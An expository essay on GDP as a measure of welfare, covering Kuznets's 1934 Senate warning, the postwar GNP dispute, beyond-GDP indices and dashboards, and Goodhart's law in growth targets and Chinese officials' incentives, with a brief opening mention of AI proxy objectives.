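# GDP as a Measure of Welfare: Kuznets's Warning and the Analogy with AI Objectives

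## What Kuznets measured in 1934 and what he warned against

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final output that an economy produces within a country's borders over a year or a quarter. "Final" means that goods that firms use up in making other goods are not counted separately, since their value is already included in the price of what the firms sell. GDP is the main measure of the size of an economy today. Its American predecessor, gross national product (GNP), covered the final output of the nation's residents and was the main US measure from the 1940s until 1991. Both are gross totals because statisticians do not subtract the wear of machines and buildings. National income, as used here, is a net total, the value of the goods and services a nation produces in a year minus everything it used up in producing them.

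Welfare, unlike output, is how well people's lives go, including what nobody buys or sells, such as health, leisure and safety. Because welfare is hard to measure, people have often used output as a proxy for it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with what it stood for once it becomes a target, meaning that people are rewarded for raising it or act in order to raise it. Writers on artificial intelligence cite GDP as a large-scale example, because AI developers also train systems to raise measurable proxies for what they want. Accounts of the GDP case usually begin with a few pages that the economist Simon Kuznets wrote for the US Senate in 1934.

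### The Senate's request and the figures

In 1932 Senator Robert La Follette, in Senate Resolution 220, directed the Commerce Department to report on national income for 1929 to 1931. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), La Follette thought more federal spending would help end the Great Depression, but deciding where to spend it took more information than anyone then collected. A lack of data had already hampered economic planning in the First World War. According to *Measures and Motivations* (Kane, 2012), a history of the early official estimates, the most comprehensive private series ran only to 1929 when the Senate took up the question, so it covered none of the slump. Willford King had compiled it for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private institute in New York.

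The department borrowed Kuznets from the NBER staff and put him in charge of both the estimates and the text. *National Income, 1929-32* added up the market value of all commodities and personal services that the country produced in a year, then subtracted the raw materials and capital equipment used up in production. The remainder was "national income produced". Kuznets also estimated "national income paid out", the money and goods that individuals received as wages, salaries, interest, dividends and the like. The difference between the two totals was business savings. A company with a net product of $1,000,000 might pay out $900,000 and keep $100,000; in a bad year it might pay out more than it produced and run down its funds.

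| Billions of dollars | 1929 | 1930 | 1931 | 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income paid out | 81.1 | 75.4 | 63.2 | 48.9 |
| Business savings | 1.9 | −5.1 | −8.6 | −9.5 |
| Income produced | 83.0 | 70.3 | 54.6 | 39.4 |

In three years, income paid out fell by 40 percent and income produced by 53 percent. Part of the decline came from falling prices. Kuznets had no price index he trusted to correct for this, but a rough comparison with the available indexes suggested that the purchasing power of income paid out had dropped by perhaps 25 percent, and the volume of income produced by 30 to 40 percent.

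The loss was also uneven. *National Income, 1929-1932* (Kuznets, 1934), a bulletin that the NBER issued in June, reported that wages had fallen by 60 percent and salaries by 41 percent in the basic industries where Kuznets could separate the two. Income from property had fallen by only 30 percent across the whole economy.

### The warning

Kuznets placed the warning before the figures, on pages 5 to 7, under the heading "Uses and Abuses of National Income Measurements". He began by observing that a single definite figure suggests, often wrongly, that the thing measured is itself simple and precise. He thought national income was especially prone to this illusion because opposing social groups fight over it, and an oversimplified argument is often the effective one in such fights. He had said something similar in an encyclopaedia article on national income, which, according to *"National Income"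 in the Encyclopaedia of the Social Sciences* (Columbia University Press), described a total that seemed objective only at first sight. In the Senate report he also acknowledged that his own total mixed accurate with approximate estimates, and that some of the figures for single industries were "at best only well-considered guesses".

Kuznets's estimates mainly covered work whose results reach a market. He left out the unpaid work of housewives and other family members in some 30 million families, although he supposed that its total value "must be imposing indeed". He excluded it because he considered it part of family life more than of the nation's business life, and because nobody had a reliable basis for valuing it. He also left out most earnings from odd jobs because he lacked data. Both omissions made the figures overstate how far production had fallen in the depression, because as paid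 work shrank, families did more for themselves and, by all indications, more people lived by odd jobs.

Market prices were another problem because they depend on who has money to spend. Kuznets observed that personal services to the rich are likely to count for much more in the national income of a country with a rich upper class than the same services would in a more equal country. A reader who wanted a total undistorted by the existing distribution of income would have to change Kuznets's estimates, "possibly in a marked fashion". The line between gross and net income was also a problem, because he had taken it from the legal and accounting habits of business.

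Besides these problems with national income as a measure of production, Kuznets described two obstacles to using it as a measure of welfare. First, nobody can measure economic welfare adequately without knowing how income is distributed among people, and the estimates did not show that. Second, no measure of income accounts for what he called its "reverse side", the intensity and unpleasantness of the effort that goes into earning it. People who have to work longer hours or do harsher work for the same income are worse off, but the income figures do not show it. He concluded that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income as defined above".

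As an example of the abuse, he wrote that people infer from a 30 percent decline in national income at constant prices that the nation's productivity has fallen 30 percent, with "a corresponding decline in its welfare". They also infer that a nation with twice the income of another is twice as well off. Such statements hold only with a host of "ifs". A few pages later he estimated that real income produced had fallen 30 to 40 percent, so a senator reading the report would have been tempted to draw the first inference. It is wrong about production because housework and odd jobs had made up some of the loss. Welfare could have fallen by more or less than income. Work in the home offset some of the loss, but wage earners bore more than their share of it, and a family with little to spare suffers more from losing a given sum. Readers cannot tell from the total alone which effect was larger.

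People often quote the conclusion without its last three words, "as defined above", which makes it read as a judgment on national income under any definition. Kuznets's claim was narrower. On the page before, he had said that income paid out, once adjusted for prices and divided by population, is "illuminating of movements in the nation's economic welfare", and that comparing such figures between years or between nations gives valuable indications of differences in welfare. He objected to people reading their own idea of welfare into a total without asking what the estimator had included and left out. A total defined differently might serve better, but part of his warning would still apply. As he said himself, no measure of income would capture the unpleasantness of work, and a redefined total would still not show who received the income.

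The passage dates from 1934, not 1937 as some reference works say. The front matter of the Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* shows that John Dickinson, the acting secretary of commerce, signed the letter of transmittal on January 3, 1934, and that the Senate referred the report to its Committee on Finance the next day. Kuznets also published on national income in 1937, and went further then than he had in 1934.

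### Proposals of 1937 and 1946

In *Concepts of National Income*, published in a conference volume, Copeland (1937) complained that Kuznets's method treated whatever an occupation earned as its contribution to the nation. By that reasoning, a "shyster" lawyer or a fly-by-night promoter who stays within the law contributes exactly what he collects. Copeland found this assumption entirely unwarranted.

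Kuznets replied in the same volume that nobody who adds up a national income can avoid deciding what is productive. The customary estimates follow society's current notions of what is productive and accept the market's valuation of it. He wanted those assumptions stated openly so that readers could reject them, and he wanted someone to try others. He asked for estimates that would start from "a more enlightened social philosophy than that of an acquisitive society" and subtract whatever did people a disservice. He named all spending on armaments, most advertising, and a good deal of finance and speculation. He thought the most important subtraction was the costs of city life, such as subways and expensive housing. Ordinary estimates count these as benefits to the residents, but Kuznets saw them largely as expenses that people have to meet in order to earn a living, more like a firm's costs.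 Subtracting them would be difficult, but he expected the resulting estimates to be much better for comparing years and nations.

Nine years later, in *Problems of Interpretation*, Kuznets (1946) examined what the ordinary total wrongly includes and what it wrongly leaves out. He wrote that, by the standards of science and broad ethics, it includes many things that satisfy no real need, such as worthless foods and medicines, household goods with no bearing on shelter or comfort, and purchases people make to impress their neighbours. He still counted them, because the estimator's working test was whether a thing was legal and found a buyer. He admitted that this test was erratic and gave the example of Prohibition, which made alcohol illegal until repeal made it legal again. The alternative was for the statistician to act as a social philosopher and overrule everyone else.

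Kuznets judged the omissions to be larger. He cited a rough estimate of $23 billion for the services of housewives in 1929, more than a quarter of that year's national income. Leaving them out makes the total too small and also distorts how it changes over time. As baking, sewing and canning move from homes to firms over the decades, they enter the figures for the first time, so growth looks faster than it was. In a boom or a war, people leave housework and casual jobs for regular employment, and in a slump many go back, so national income swings more widely than a fuller total would. He had noticed a specific case of this bias in the depression figures.

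Finally, Kuznets discussed what "some may consider the gravest omission", the burden that production places on workers. Long hours leave them little time to enjoy what they earn, and dull or exhausting work wears them down. Kuznets doubted that anyone could measure these burdens in terms comparable with output. He was not even sure whether they were growing or shrinking, because hours had become shorter and machines had taken over much heavy labour, but some people held that work had become more monotonous.

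By 1946 Kuznets had also grown more careful about what he subtracted. He still asked whether a bus fare to work was a benefit to the rider or an expense of the job. But he reasoned that if education is only preparation for a livelihood and a home is only equipment for a worker, then all consumption becomes a cost of production and nothing is left to count as its result. In 1937 he had wanted all armament spending taken out, but he now allowed that in a major war one could defend counting military output in full, as a temporary goal of its own. These second thoughts were reasonable, but they show how much a total meant to measure welfare depends on the judgement of whoever draws it up. Later economists who tried to measure welfare had the same problem.

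### The dispute over GNP

Kuznets neither invented GDP nor disowned it, though a popular story says he did both. King had already carried estimates of national income back to 1909, and another economist, Clark Warburton, first used the term GNP, as Kane notes. The full systems of national accounts in which GNP and GDP took their modern form were largely the work of others, including Richard Stone and James Meade in Britain and Ragnar Frisch in Norway. *Simon Kuznets' Contribution to Economics* (Lundberg, 1971) records that Kuznets had no part in designing such systems, took little interest in them and was rather critical of them. GDP did not become the featured American measure until 1991, six years after his death.

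Kuznets also stood by the estimates he had made. According to Fogel's biographical memoir, *Simon S. Kuznets*, Kuznets used national income accounting during the Second World War to set production targets for the military and civilian parts of the economy. In 1946, after listing the figures' faults, he called it a "counsel of despair" to give them up or confine them to academic circles. He thought society would look for some yardstick of economic success anyway, so the choice was between letting people take the figures at face value and teaching them what the figures assume.

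Kuznets did oppose the Commerce Department's new total. Milton Gilbert, who directed the department's estimates from 1941, developed it for a practical purpose, and Kane reconstructs the arithmetic. Early in 1942 the White House planned to spend $56 billion on defence in 1943. To find out how much that would leave for civilian use, analysts subtracted defence spending from national income. This gave $81 billion for 1941 (94 minus 13) and $54 billion for 1943 (110 minus 56), so civilian use would apparently have to fall by a third.

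Gilbert objected that the subtraction mixed two kinds of valuation. The defence figure used the prices the government would pay, which include business taxes and depreciation, while national income excludes both. Business taxes could help pay for the war, and firms could put off replacing old machines. GNP included both items, so the war effort looked more affordable when compared with GNP. Gilbert also broke GNP down by use. He estimated that about 42 percent of the extra war output would come from more jobs, longer hours and higher productivity, and 48 percent from cuts to private investment and durable consumer goods. Only about 10 percent would come from cuts to other consumption, such as food and clothing, and to the government's civilian spending.

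After the war the department kept GNP at the centre of its accounts, and in 1948 Kuznets attacked them in print. His main complaint was about how they treated government. He had always tried to treat it as a producer that serves both citizens and firms. The price of what firms sell already includes the value of the government services they use, much as the price of steel includes the value of coal. The department instead treated government as a final buyer and counted everything it bought. Kuznets thought this counted some services twice, and that more public spending would by definition register as growth, whether or not anyone was better off. He had written in 1945 that production "was for man, not man for production". He also thought the department's method would make comparisons between war and peace misleading, since a tank and a tractor of equal price added equally to the total.

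Gilbert and his colleagues George Jaszi, Edward Denison and Charles Schwartz wrote a joint answer. They classified purchases by type of buyer, counting as final everything households and governments buy and the buildings and equipment firms buy, but not the materials firms use up. Any two statisticians can apply that rule and agree. They thought it impractical to sort purchases by whether they truly benefit anyone, and Jaszi held that nobody could separate the services a government provides to business from those it provides to citizens. Removing what Kuznets came to call "regrettable necessities", such as the cost of commuting, would require bold assumptions about how social and political conditions had changed over time. It would also replace recorded transactions, which officials needed for managing budgets and inflation, with large invented ones. Jaszi later counted helping to bring Kuznets's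 idea of the national product "down to earth" among his main achievements.

Gilbert had the stronger case on the practical question, and Kuznets had partly accepted it. In 1946 he agreed that gross totals were useful for studying short-run changes and for planning a war, and suggested only that "total expenditures" would be a better name for the department's version. He called the valuation of government services "essentially an insoluble problem" and described his own solutions to it as arbitrary. His logical objection was harder to answer. Calling a purchase final implies that it serves some end of economic life, and a rule that counts everything a government buys as final assumes this of every purchase. The rule usefully spares statisticians from judging each item, but it gives no reason to treat the total as a benefit to the public.

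Arthur Okun, who had chaired President Lyndon Johnson's Council of Economic Advisers, took Gilbert's side in 1971, when concern about pollution had revived the demand for a GNP that would measure welfare. He urged the department's statisticians to resist. GNP measured output from market activity, he argued, and market prices gave them a common scale for adding it up. Much of what matters to social welfare has no price, and officials who supplied one would be putting their own values into a statistic that people of all persuasions had to use. Okun did not think a higher GNP meant a better society, and he wanted to keep welfare judgements out of the total so that nobody would have reason to mistake it for a measure of welfare.

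## How well GDP tracks welfare, and what has been proposed beside it

The best argument for using output as a proxy for welfare also rests on the market prices that Okun defended as a common scale. The argument holds only under certain conditions, and most of the measures economists have proposed alongside GDP are meant to correct for the failure of one of them.

### The argument from prices

Suppose a loaf of bread costs $4 and a bus ride costs $2. If one more loaf were worth more to a shopper than two more rides, she would buy more bread and ride less, and she would go on shifting money until one more loaf was worth exactly two rides. At that point the prices match what one more unit of each good is worth to her. If she has ten more loaves and five fewer rides the next year, her gain is worth about 10 × $4 − 5 × $2 = $30. For any number of goods, with prices p and changes in quantity Δq,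 the rule is:

change in welfare (in dollars) ≈ p₁Δq₁ + p₂Δq₂ + … + pₙΔqₙ

Statisticians do nearly the same calculation when they measure the growth of real consumption, which is the largest part of GDP in most countries. The argument applies less directly to investment, since people don't value a new factory for its own sake, but the price a firm pays for one should roughly reflect the consumption it will make possible later.

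The rule works only for small changes. A price shows what the last unit is worth to the buyer, and the earlier units are usually worth more. A household with a small water bill would pay many times that amount rather than go without water, so the bill understates what the household would lose if the supply failed.

GDP also tracks welfare only if production does no unpriced harm. Katrín Jakobsdóttir and Nicola Sturgeon, the former leaders of Iceland and Scotland, give the standard examples in *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP* (2026): GDP rises when someone fells a forest and when workers clean up an oil spill. The forest is the better example, because statisticians count the timber and subtract nothing for the loss of the trees. They don't subtract the damage from the spill either, but the clean-up raises GDP only if the workers and equipment would otherwise have produced less.

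GDP also tracks welfare well only if nothing important lies outside the market. Most of the omissions Kuznets listed, from housework to the strain of earning a living, violate this condition. A worker who chooses to give up a tenth of her pay for a tenth more free time lowers GDP but makes herself better off.

Finally, GDP tracks welfare only if an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. Economists often assume that a person's utility, the benefit she gets from what she consumes, rises with the logarithm of her consumption, so that a 10 percent gain is worth the same to a poor person as to a rich one. On that assumption, an extra $1,000 adds ln(11,000/10,000) = 0.095 to the utility of someone living on $10,000 and ln(101,000/100,000) = 0.010 to that of someone living on $100,000. GDP rises by $1,000 in both cases. It can even rise while total utility falls. If the richer person gains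 $5,000 and the poorer one loses $1,000, GDP rises by $4,000, but the richer person's utility rises by only 0.049 while the poorer person's falls by 0.105. Using the logarithm is a judgement about how fast the value of an extra dollar declines as consumption rises. The discrepancy between GDP and welfare is smaller if that value declines more slowly, and disappears only if it does not decline at all.

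### How large the errors are

GDP could still be a good proxy for welfare even though these conditions fail and its statisticians leave most of welfare out, because people in countries with high output also tend to live long and have clean water. Jones and Klenow (2016) tested this in *Beyond GDP?* by calculating consumption-equivalent welfare, the share of a reference country's consumption that would leave a person as well off as in the country being measured.

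They imagine a person who will live the life of a randomly chosen resident of some country, without knowing in advance whether it will be a rich or a poor life, a long or a short one. They then ask by what factor, λ, they would have to multiply all consumption in the United States to make a random American life exactly as attractive. In the simplest version of their calculation, a year of life in a country has the expected utility

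u = ū + log c + v(ℓ) − ½σ²

Here c is average consumption and v(ℓ) is the value of leisure. The term ½σ² is a deduction for inequality, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of consumption, and it follows from the same logarithmic utility as the $1,000 example. The constant ū sets how much a year of life is worth in itself. A whole life is worth u multiplied by life expectancy, e. If the subscript US marks the American values, λ has to satisfy e_US × (u_US + log λ) = e × u, which gives

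log λ = (u − u_US) + ((e − e_US) / e_US) × u

The first bracket covers differences in consumption, leisure and inequality between the two countries. The second term adds the value of extra years of life or subtracts the value of missing ones.

Jones and Klenow put French welfare in 2005 at 92 percent of the American level, although France's GDP per person was only 67 percent of the American figure. French consumption per person was lower still, at 60 percent. But the French lived about 80 years, against 77 for Americans, and shared consumption more equally. They also worked less, averaging 535 hours a year per person against 877, counting people without jobs. South Africa's GDP per person was 16 percent of the American figure, but Jones and Klenow put its welfare at only 7 percent, mostly because South Africans died much younger.

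Jones and Klenow found a correlation of 0.98 between welfare and GDP per person across all the countries in their data. In the 13 countries for which they had detailed household surveys, however, the median gap between the two was about 35 percent. Both findings can hold because incomes differ so much between countries. GDP per person in the United States was more than seventy times that of Malawi, the poorest of the 13, so an error of a third hardly affects the ranking. GDP is therefore a good guide to whether people live better in the United States or in Malawi, but a poor guide when the choice is between the United States and France. Most political arguments about economic performance compare countries with incomes about as close as those two, or one country with itself a few years earlier.

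The 92 percent figure depends on some debatable choices. Jones and Klenow set ū so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth about $6 million, and a lower value would shrink the French advantage from longer lives. They also count all time outside paid work as leisure, including housework and job hunting. French unemployment was high in 2005, so some of the French advantage in leisure was probably involuntary. The measure also leaves out the environment, crime and political freedom.

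In *Is Growth Obsolete?*, Nordhaus and Tobin (1972) adjusted the US national accounts to measure welfare. They added the value of leisure, housework and the services of durable goods, and subtracted items such as defence, commuting and the unpleasantness of city life. The sustainable version of their measure grew by about 1.1 percent a year per person between 1929 and 1965, more slowly than net national product, which grew by 1.7 percent.

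Some corrections raise measured growth. *Measuring the Right Things Reveals a Stronger Europe* (Brosio and Giovannini, 2026) reports that British output per hour grew by 7.2 percent between 2005 and 2018 on the standard measure, but by 9.9 percent when unpaid work and cuts in emissions are included. Accounting for free digital services could also raise growth, because a free app adds nothing to the sum of price times quantity, however much people use it. Zero may be the right value for the last minute someone spends on the app, but not for the arrival of a whole new service.

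In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) therefore add an estimate of what new and free goods are worth to the people who use them. The estimate comes from experiments in which participants choose between keeping a good and giving it up for a sum of money. The experiments are "incentive-compatible", which means that participants do best by answering truthfully, usually because the experimenters carry out some of the choices for real. In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2023) estimated that Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to the growth of welfare, and improvements in smartphones about 0.63 points. The smartphone figure is large compared with the growth of American GDP per person, which Brosio and Giovannini report was 25 percent between 2010 and 2023, or about 1.7 percent a year.

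The Facebook estimate has its own weakness, because the payment a person would require to leave a social network depends on whether her friends are still there. She might demand a high price to leave alone and still prefer that everyone left together, and asking people one at a time cannot reveal that preference. The method addresses the condition about small changes but not the one about unpriced harm.

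### The 2009 commission and its dashboard

All of these measures still produce one number. In early 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, dissatisfied with the available statistics on the economy and society, set up a commission that recommended a different approach. The economist Joseph Stiglitz chaired it, Amartya Sen advised it and Jean-Paul Fitoussi coordinated its work. Its September 2009 report is usually called the Stiglitz-Sen-Fitoussi report.

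The commission separated how well people live now from whether they can keep living that well. Present well-being depends on income, but also on health, education, work, political voice, social ties, surroundings and security. Sustainability depends on what people pass on to later generations, including natural resources, buildings and machines, skills and institutions. A country can raise present well-being for decades by running down what it passes on. The commission compared a single number combining the two to a car meter that adds the speed to the fuel left in the tank, so that the driver can't work out either.

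For material living standards, the commission asked statisticians to emphasise household income and consumption over production, consider them together with wealth, show how all three are distributed, and cover unpaid work. It wanted better measures of health and other aspects of quality of life, including surveys that ask people how satisfied they are. For sustainability, it recommended a dashboard, a set of indicators reported side by side rather than combined into one number.

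The commission had a practical reason for this. To put forests, machines and schooling into one total, a statistician needs a price for each that reflects how useful it will be to people decades from now. Markets provide no such price for most of nature, and nobody knows what later generations will want or be able to replace. The commission preferred to track some things in physical units, such as the concentration of greenhouse gases, because a sum of money can hide how close a country or the world is to a dangerous threshold. It was less strict about present well-being, accepting that people would want summary figures and asking statistical offices to publish the data anyone would need to build different ones.

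Stiglitz and Fitoussi later wrote *Beyond GDP* with the statistician Martine Durand. They argue that relying too heavily on GDP misled policy makers who failed to see the 2008 financial crisis coming. That is plausible, because output can grow for years on borrowing that households and banks cannot sustain. But figures on debt and house prices existed at the time, and a dashboard would have helped only if it had included them and somebody had acted on them.

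### The United Nations proposal of 2026

In 2024 UN member states asked for a limited set of indicators that "complement and go beyond" GDP. In May 2025 the Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, with the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig as co-chairs and Stiglitz and Durand among the members. A year later the group published *Counting What Counts* (2026), which quotes Kuznets's warning near the start but omits the words "as defined above".

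The group proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators in four parts.

| Part of the dashboard | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Conflict deaths per 100,000 people; greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household disposable income per person; healthy life expectancy; loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1 percent; women's hourly earnings as a proportion of men's |
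| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Stock of produced capital; share of people who say most people can be trusted |

The group left GDP out of its 31 indicators. It expects governments to keep publishing GDP, and credits growth with paying for schools and health systems and with indirectly lengthening lives. It chose household disposable income as its material indicator, in line with the 2009 commission's recommendation. The division between present and future also comes from that commission, but the group added the first part of the table, partly to keep a country's gains in machines or skills from masking damage to nature.

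Close to half of the indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in 2015, so many countries already collect the data. At a UN event in July 2026, Mexico reported that it had mapped 21 of the 31. Delay is a bigger problem. Governments publish GDP every quarter, but the figures for several of the proposed indicators arrive two to four years late, too late to influence a budget or an election. The British Office for National Statistics deals with this by publishing some measures quarterly and others annually. Its *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) draws on seven quarterly headline measures and 59 annual measures.

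### One index or many indicators

The expert group recommended developing a few headline figures to go with the dashboard, but its members could not agree on which. They described two candidates. One would take household disposable income per person and adjust it up or down according to whether a country is more or less equal than a fixed reference level. The other would reduce that adjusted income wherever health, the environment or some other part of life falls short of a benchmark.

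Both require weights. A statistician who combines income with inequality has to decide how much average income a society should give up for a more equal distribution. Using a logarithm in the $1,000 example fixed that trade-off. The UN's older Human Development Index gives equal weight to income, education and length of life, a choice the expert group calls transparent but "essentially arbitrary". Deriving weights statistically from patterns in the data only hides the judgement. The group's second candidate would instead use people's own preferences, as Jones and Klenow do when they value a year of life. Researchers have usable estimates of those preferences for life expectancy, but not yet for several of the other dimensions. Nordhaus and Tobin had the same difficulty deciding which spending benefits anyone, and half-seriously wondered whether "all our wants are just regrettable necessities",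 in which case there would be no net welfare to measure.

Different measures of welfare can rank economies differently. Between 2010 and 2023, GDP per person grew by 25 percent in the United States and 17 percent in the European Union. On an index from the European Commission's research centre, well-being rose by 9.5 points in the EU and 1.2 in the United States. When the researchers adjusted income for life expectancy and inequality, they found that the EU had overtaken the United States by 2022. Brosio and Giovannini, who report these results, present them as evidence that Europe is stronger than it looks. Giovannini co-authored the study and sat on the UN group. The figures show that GDP growth misses something, but a reader who cares less about inequality than the researchers did could accept the data and reject the ranking.

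A dashboard avoids that dispute only until someone has to make a decision. If poverty falls while air quality gets worse, the indicators cannot show whether the country is better off, as the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP concedes. A finance minister choosing between two programmes will still weigh one against the other, and citizens may never learn what weights she used. A government can also draw attention to whichever indicators have improved. Livia Bizikova of the International Institute for Sustainable Development warns that a dashboard with too many indicators may reach only small groups of decision makers and highly engaged readers.

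GDP is also an index, but it has an advantage over both alternatives because its weights are market prices, which statisticians don't have to invent, although they are distorted in all the ways described above. Any broader index loses that advantage. This seems justified for comparing present living conditions, provided that the weights are public and readers can change them, because people can challenge a stated weight more easily than a private one. The 2009 commission's case for separate gauges still holds for sustainability, because people alive now can say how they would trade income against health, but nobody can ask later generations what they would accept in return for a damaged climate.

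Governments have not agreed on what to report beside GDP. UN member states opened talks in May 2026, and in *Towards A New Compass of Progress*, Tsuyuki-Tomlinson (2026) wrote that they might take years. In September, member states received a summary of more than 160 submissions. Some contributors wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and others wanted a single composite index. According to the United Nations (2026), the talks resumed on November 10 under Spain and Malaysia, with consultations planned before any negotiation of a General Assembly resolution.

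## Whether societies optimize GDP, and what happens when they do

The choice of what to publish beside GDP matters most if people act on the figure. Critics of GDP often fail to distinguish three things. Someone who assumes that a rise in output means an equal rise in welfare is misreading the statistic, which is the mistake Kuznets warned the Senate about. A government that sets out to raise GDP has adopted it as a goal. An official whose superiors promote her for fast growth is rewarded for raising it.

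Misreading GDP does not by itself make the figure less accurate. People have a reason to change what the economy produces or what statisticians report only if GDP is a goal or is tied to a reward, so Goodhart's law can apply only in those cases. Misreading GDP can lead someone to set such a goal or reward because, as the Stiglitz-Sen-Fitoussi commission argued, what governments measure affects what they do.

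When economists met at Princeton in 1971 to discuss the national accounts, critics were already attacking GNP "both as a goal of national effort and as a measuring rod", as Moss (1973) noted in his *Introduction to "The Measurement of Economic and Social Performance"*. Some complained that the pursuit of growth distorted national priorities and damaged the environment, and others complained that the figures left out pollution. Statisticians can answer the second complaint by measuring pollution, but the first is about what governments do.

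### What the claim requires

The claim that a society harmed itself by optimizing GDP requires evidence that somebody aimed at GDP, that their actions raised it, and that welfare ended up lower than it would have been without the target. This can be true even if welfare rose for decades under the target, since it might have risen more without it.

Suppose a person divides 16 hours a day between work and leisure. She produces one unit of output per hour worked, and her welfare is ln(output) + ln(leisure).

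| Hours worked | Output | Hours of leisure | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 3.87 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 4.16 |
| 12 | 12 | 4 | 3.87 |
| 15 | 15 | 1 | 2.71 |

Going from 4 to 8 hours raises both output and welfare. At 12 hours she produces three times as much as at 4 but is no better off, and at 15 hours she is much worse off. If she works h hours, a little more work raises her welfare at the rate 1/h through higher output and lowers it at the rate 1/(16 − h) through lost leisure. These rates are equal at 8 hours, so output is a good proxy for her welfare up to that point, but raising it further makes her worse off. Working 12 hours leaves her only as well off as working 8 hours and losing a quarter of her output.

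Jones and Klenow found a correlation of 0.98 between GDP and welfare. This describes countries as they were, and cannot show what would happen in a country that pushed output further than its people would choose. Similarly, a statistician who had only observed people working between 4 and 8 hours a day would find that output and welfare always rose together, but could not tell from this what happens at 12 hours.

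A person who sets her own hours stops at 8. She works 12 only if she misjudges her interests or if her hours are set by someone who gains from her output without bearing the loss of her leisure. Whether societies over-optimize GDP therefore depends largely on whether anyone is in that position.

### The OECD's target of 1961

In November 1961 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a new body of twenty countries in Europe and North America, held its first ministerial council. The ministers set a "collective target" of 50 percent growth in real GNP between 1960 and 1970, or about 4.1 percent a year. Reaching the target would take "deliberate national economic policies", according to their communiqué, which appears in Hansard (1961), the record of the British Parliament.

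The ministers had clearly adopted GNP as one of several goals. They wanted growth because they expected it to raise living standards, keep employment high, support freer trade and pay for more aid to poor countries. They also wanted stable prices and balanced international payments, and treated both as conditions for growth. The communiqué allowed individual countries to fall short of 50 percent and set no penalty.

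The OECD countries beat the target. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe welcomed the result in its *Reply to the memorandum from the Secretary General* (1970) and noted that ministers had set a new target of 65 percent growth for the 1970s, about 5.1 percent a year. It also warned that the public attached too much importance to GNP growth, which might lead countries to put resources to the wrong uses.

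The Assembly gave no evidence that this had happened. Beating the target also doesn't show that the target raised output, since most member countries had already grown substantially during the 1950s without one. The episode is good evidence that governments aimed at GNP, but not that doing so changed much, for better or worse.

### Promotion and growth in China

China is a better test, because the Communist Party appoints local leaders and can reward them directly for growth. *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) examines the careers of top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995. Leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average growth over a leader's time in office mattered more than growth in a single year, as one would expect if the party was trying to separate ability from luck.

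Su and Tao (2024), in *Meritocracy or Patronage?*, dispute this finding. They report that an attempt to replicate it in 2010 failed once the researchers corrected errors in the data. Their own data cover provincial party secretaries and governors from 1978 to 2020, with 2,599 yearly observations. For each leader, they compared the province's growth with the national rate and averaged the result over the leader's time in office. They found no effect of this average on promotion in any period.

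Having worked with the country's top leader did help officials get promoted. In the raw figures, 16.7 percent of connected officials were promoted in a given year, compared with 10 percent of the others. Able people might both produce growth and make useful friends, so Su and Tao also compared each official with himself before and after a change in the party's top leadership. Because that comparison sets aside lasting differences between officials, it could miss a reward for being consistently good at producing growth.

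However, a 2025 meta-analysis of more than 60 studies found that economic performance had the strongest association with promotion, according to *Climate goals for officials + Textile sector + Alcohol industry* (2026) by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. But pooling studies does not remove a flaw that many of them share, and Su and Tao criticize some earlier work for ignoring personal connections.

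It is therefore uncertain whether growth won promotions for provincial leaders. Goodhart's law can apply even if it didn't, because officials act on what they expect their superiors to reward. *The Xi Doctrine Zeros in on "High-Quality Development" for China's Economic Future* (Ma, 2026) describes GDP growth as the measure by which the whole system judged its politicians. A new road adds to GDP while workers are building it, even if few people ever drive on it. The official who ordered it may have moved to a better post by the time the debt is due. Ma attributes considerable waste and local debt to this way of pursuing growth. Officials could also take farmland and sell developers the right to use it. Economists have found that rural people were more likely to lose land where the local party secretary had a stronger incentive to seek promotion.

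Along with these costs came very large gains. As Su and Tao note, China's GDP grew by an average of 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2019, and hundreds of millions of people escaped poverty. If competition for promotion contributed to that growth, it probably raised welfare for much of the period, like the move from 4 to 8 hours of work. Building roads and buildings that stayed empty was more like the move from 8 to 12 hours, which lowers welfare.

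### Inflated output figures

Officials can also raise reported GDP without raising output. Local governments in China fund the local statistical bureaus and control promotions there. Because this gives the bureaus a reason to exaggerate, the National Bureau of Statistics in Beijing makes its own estimate of national GDP instead of adding up the provinces' figures.

*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that from the mid-2000s the provinces' GDP added up to about 5 percent more than national GDP. On the production side, the whole gap came from industry. On the spending side, it came from investment. By 2016 the provinces' combined investment figures exceeded the national figure by about 13 percent of national GDP, partly offset by lower figures for net exports. Consumption figures almost matched. This pattern fits the incentives of local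 governments, which had targets for both growth and investment.

Chen and colleagues then asked whether Beijing had corrected the figures enough. Because firms pay value-added tax on what they produce, the researchers used tax revenue to re-estimate output in industry, construction and trade. The official corrections looked roughly right until 2007 or 2008 and too small afterwards. By their main estimate, growth between 2010 and 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points a year lower than the official rate, which would leave GDP about a tenth smaller by the end of the period. A second method used electricity consumption, rail freight, night-time light and other indicators that are harder for local officials to manipulate. It also suggested that the corrections after 2008 were too small.

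In the mid-1990s, however, the provinces' figures added up to 4 to 6 percent less than national GDP, even though Li and Zhou found that the party was already rewarding growth by then. The timing fits better with Su and Tao's account, in which the formal system for assessing officials emerged only in the second half of the 1990s. Either way, the later gap probably had more than one cause, since the provincial total went from below national GDP to above it.

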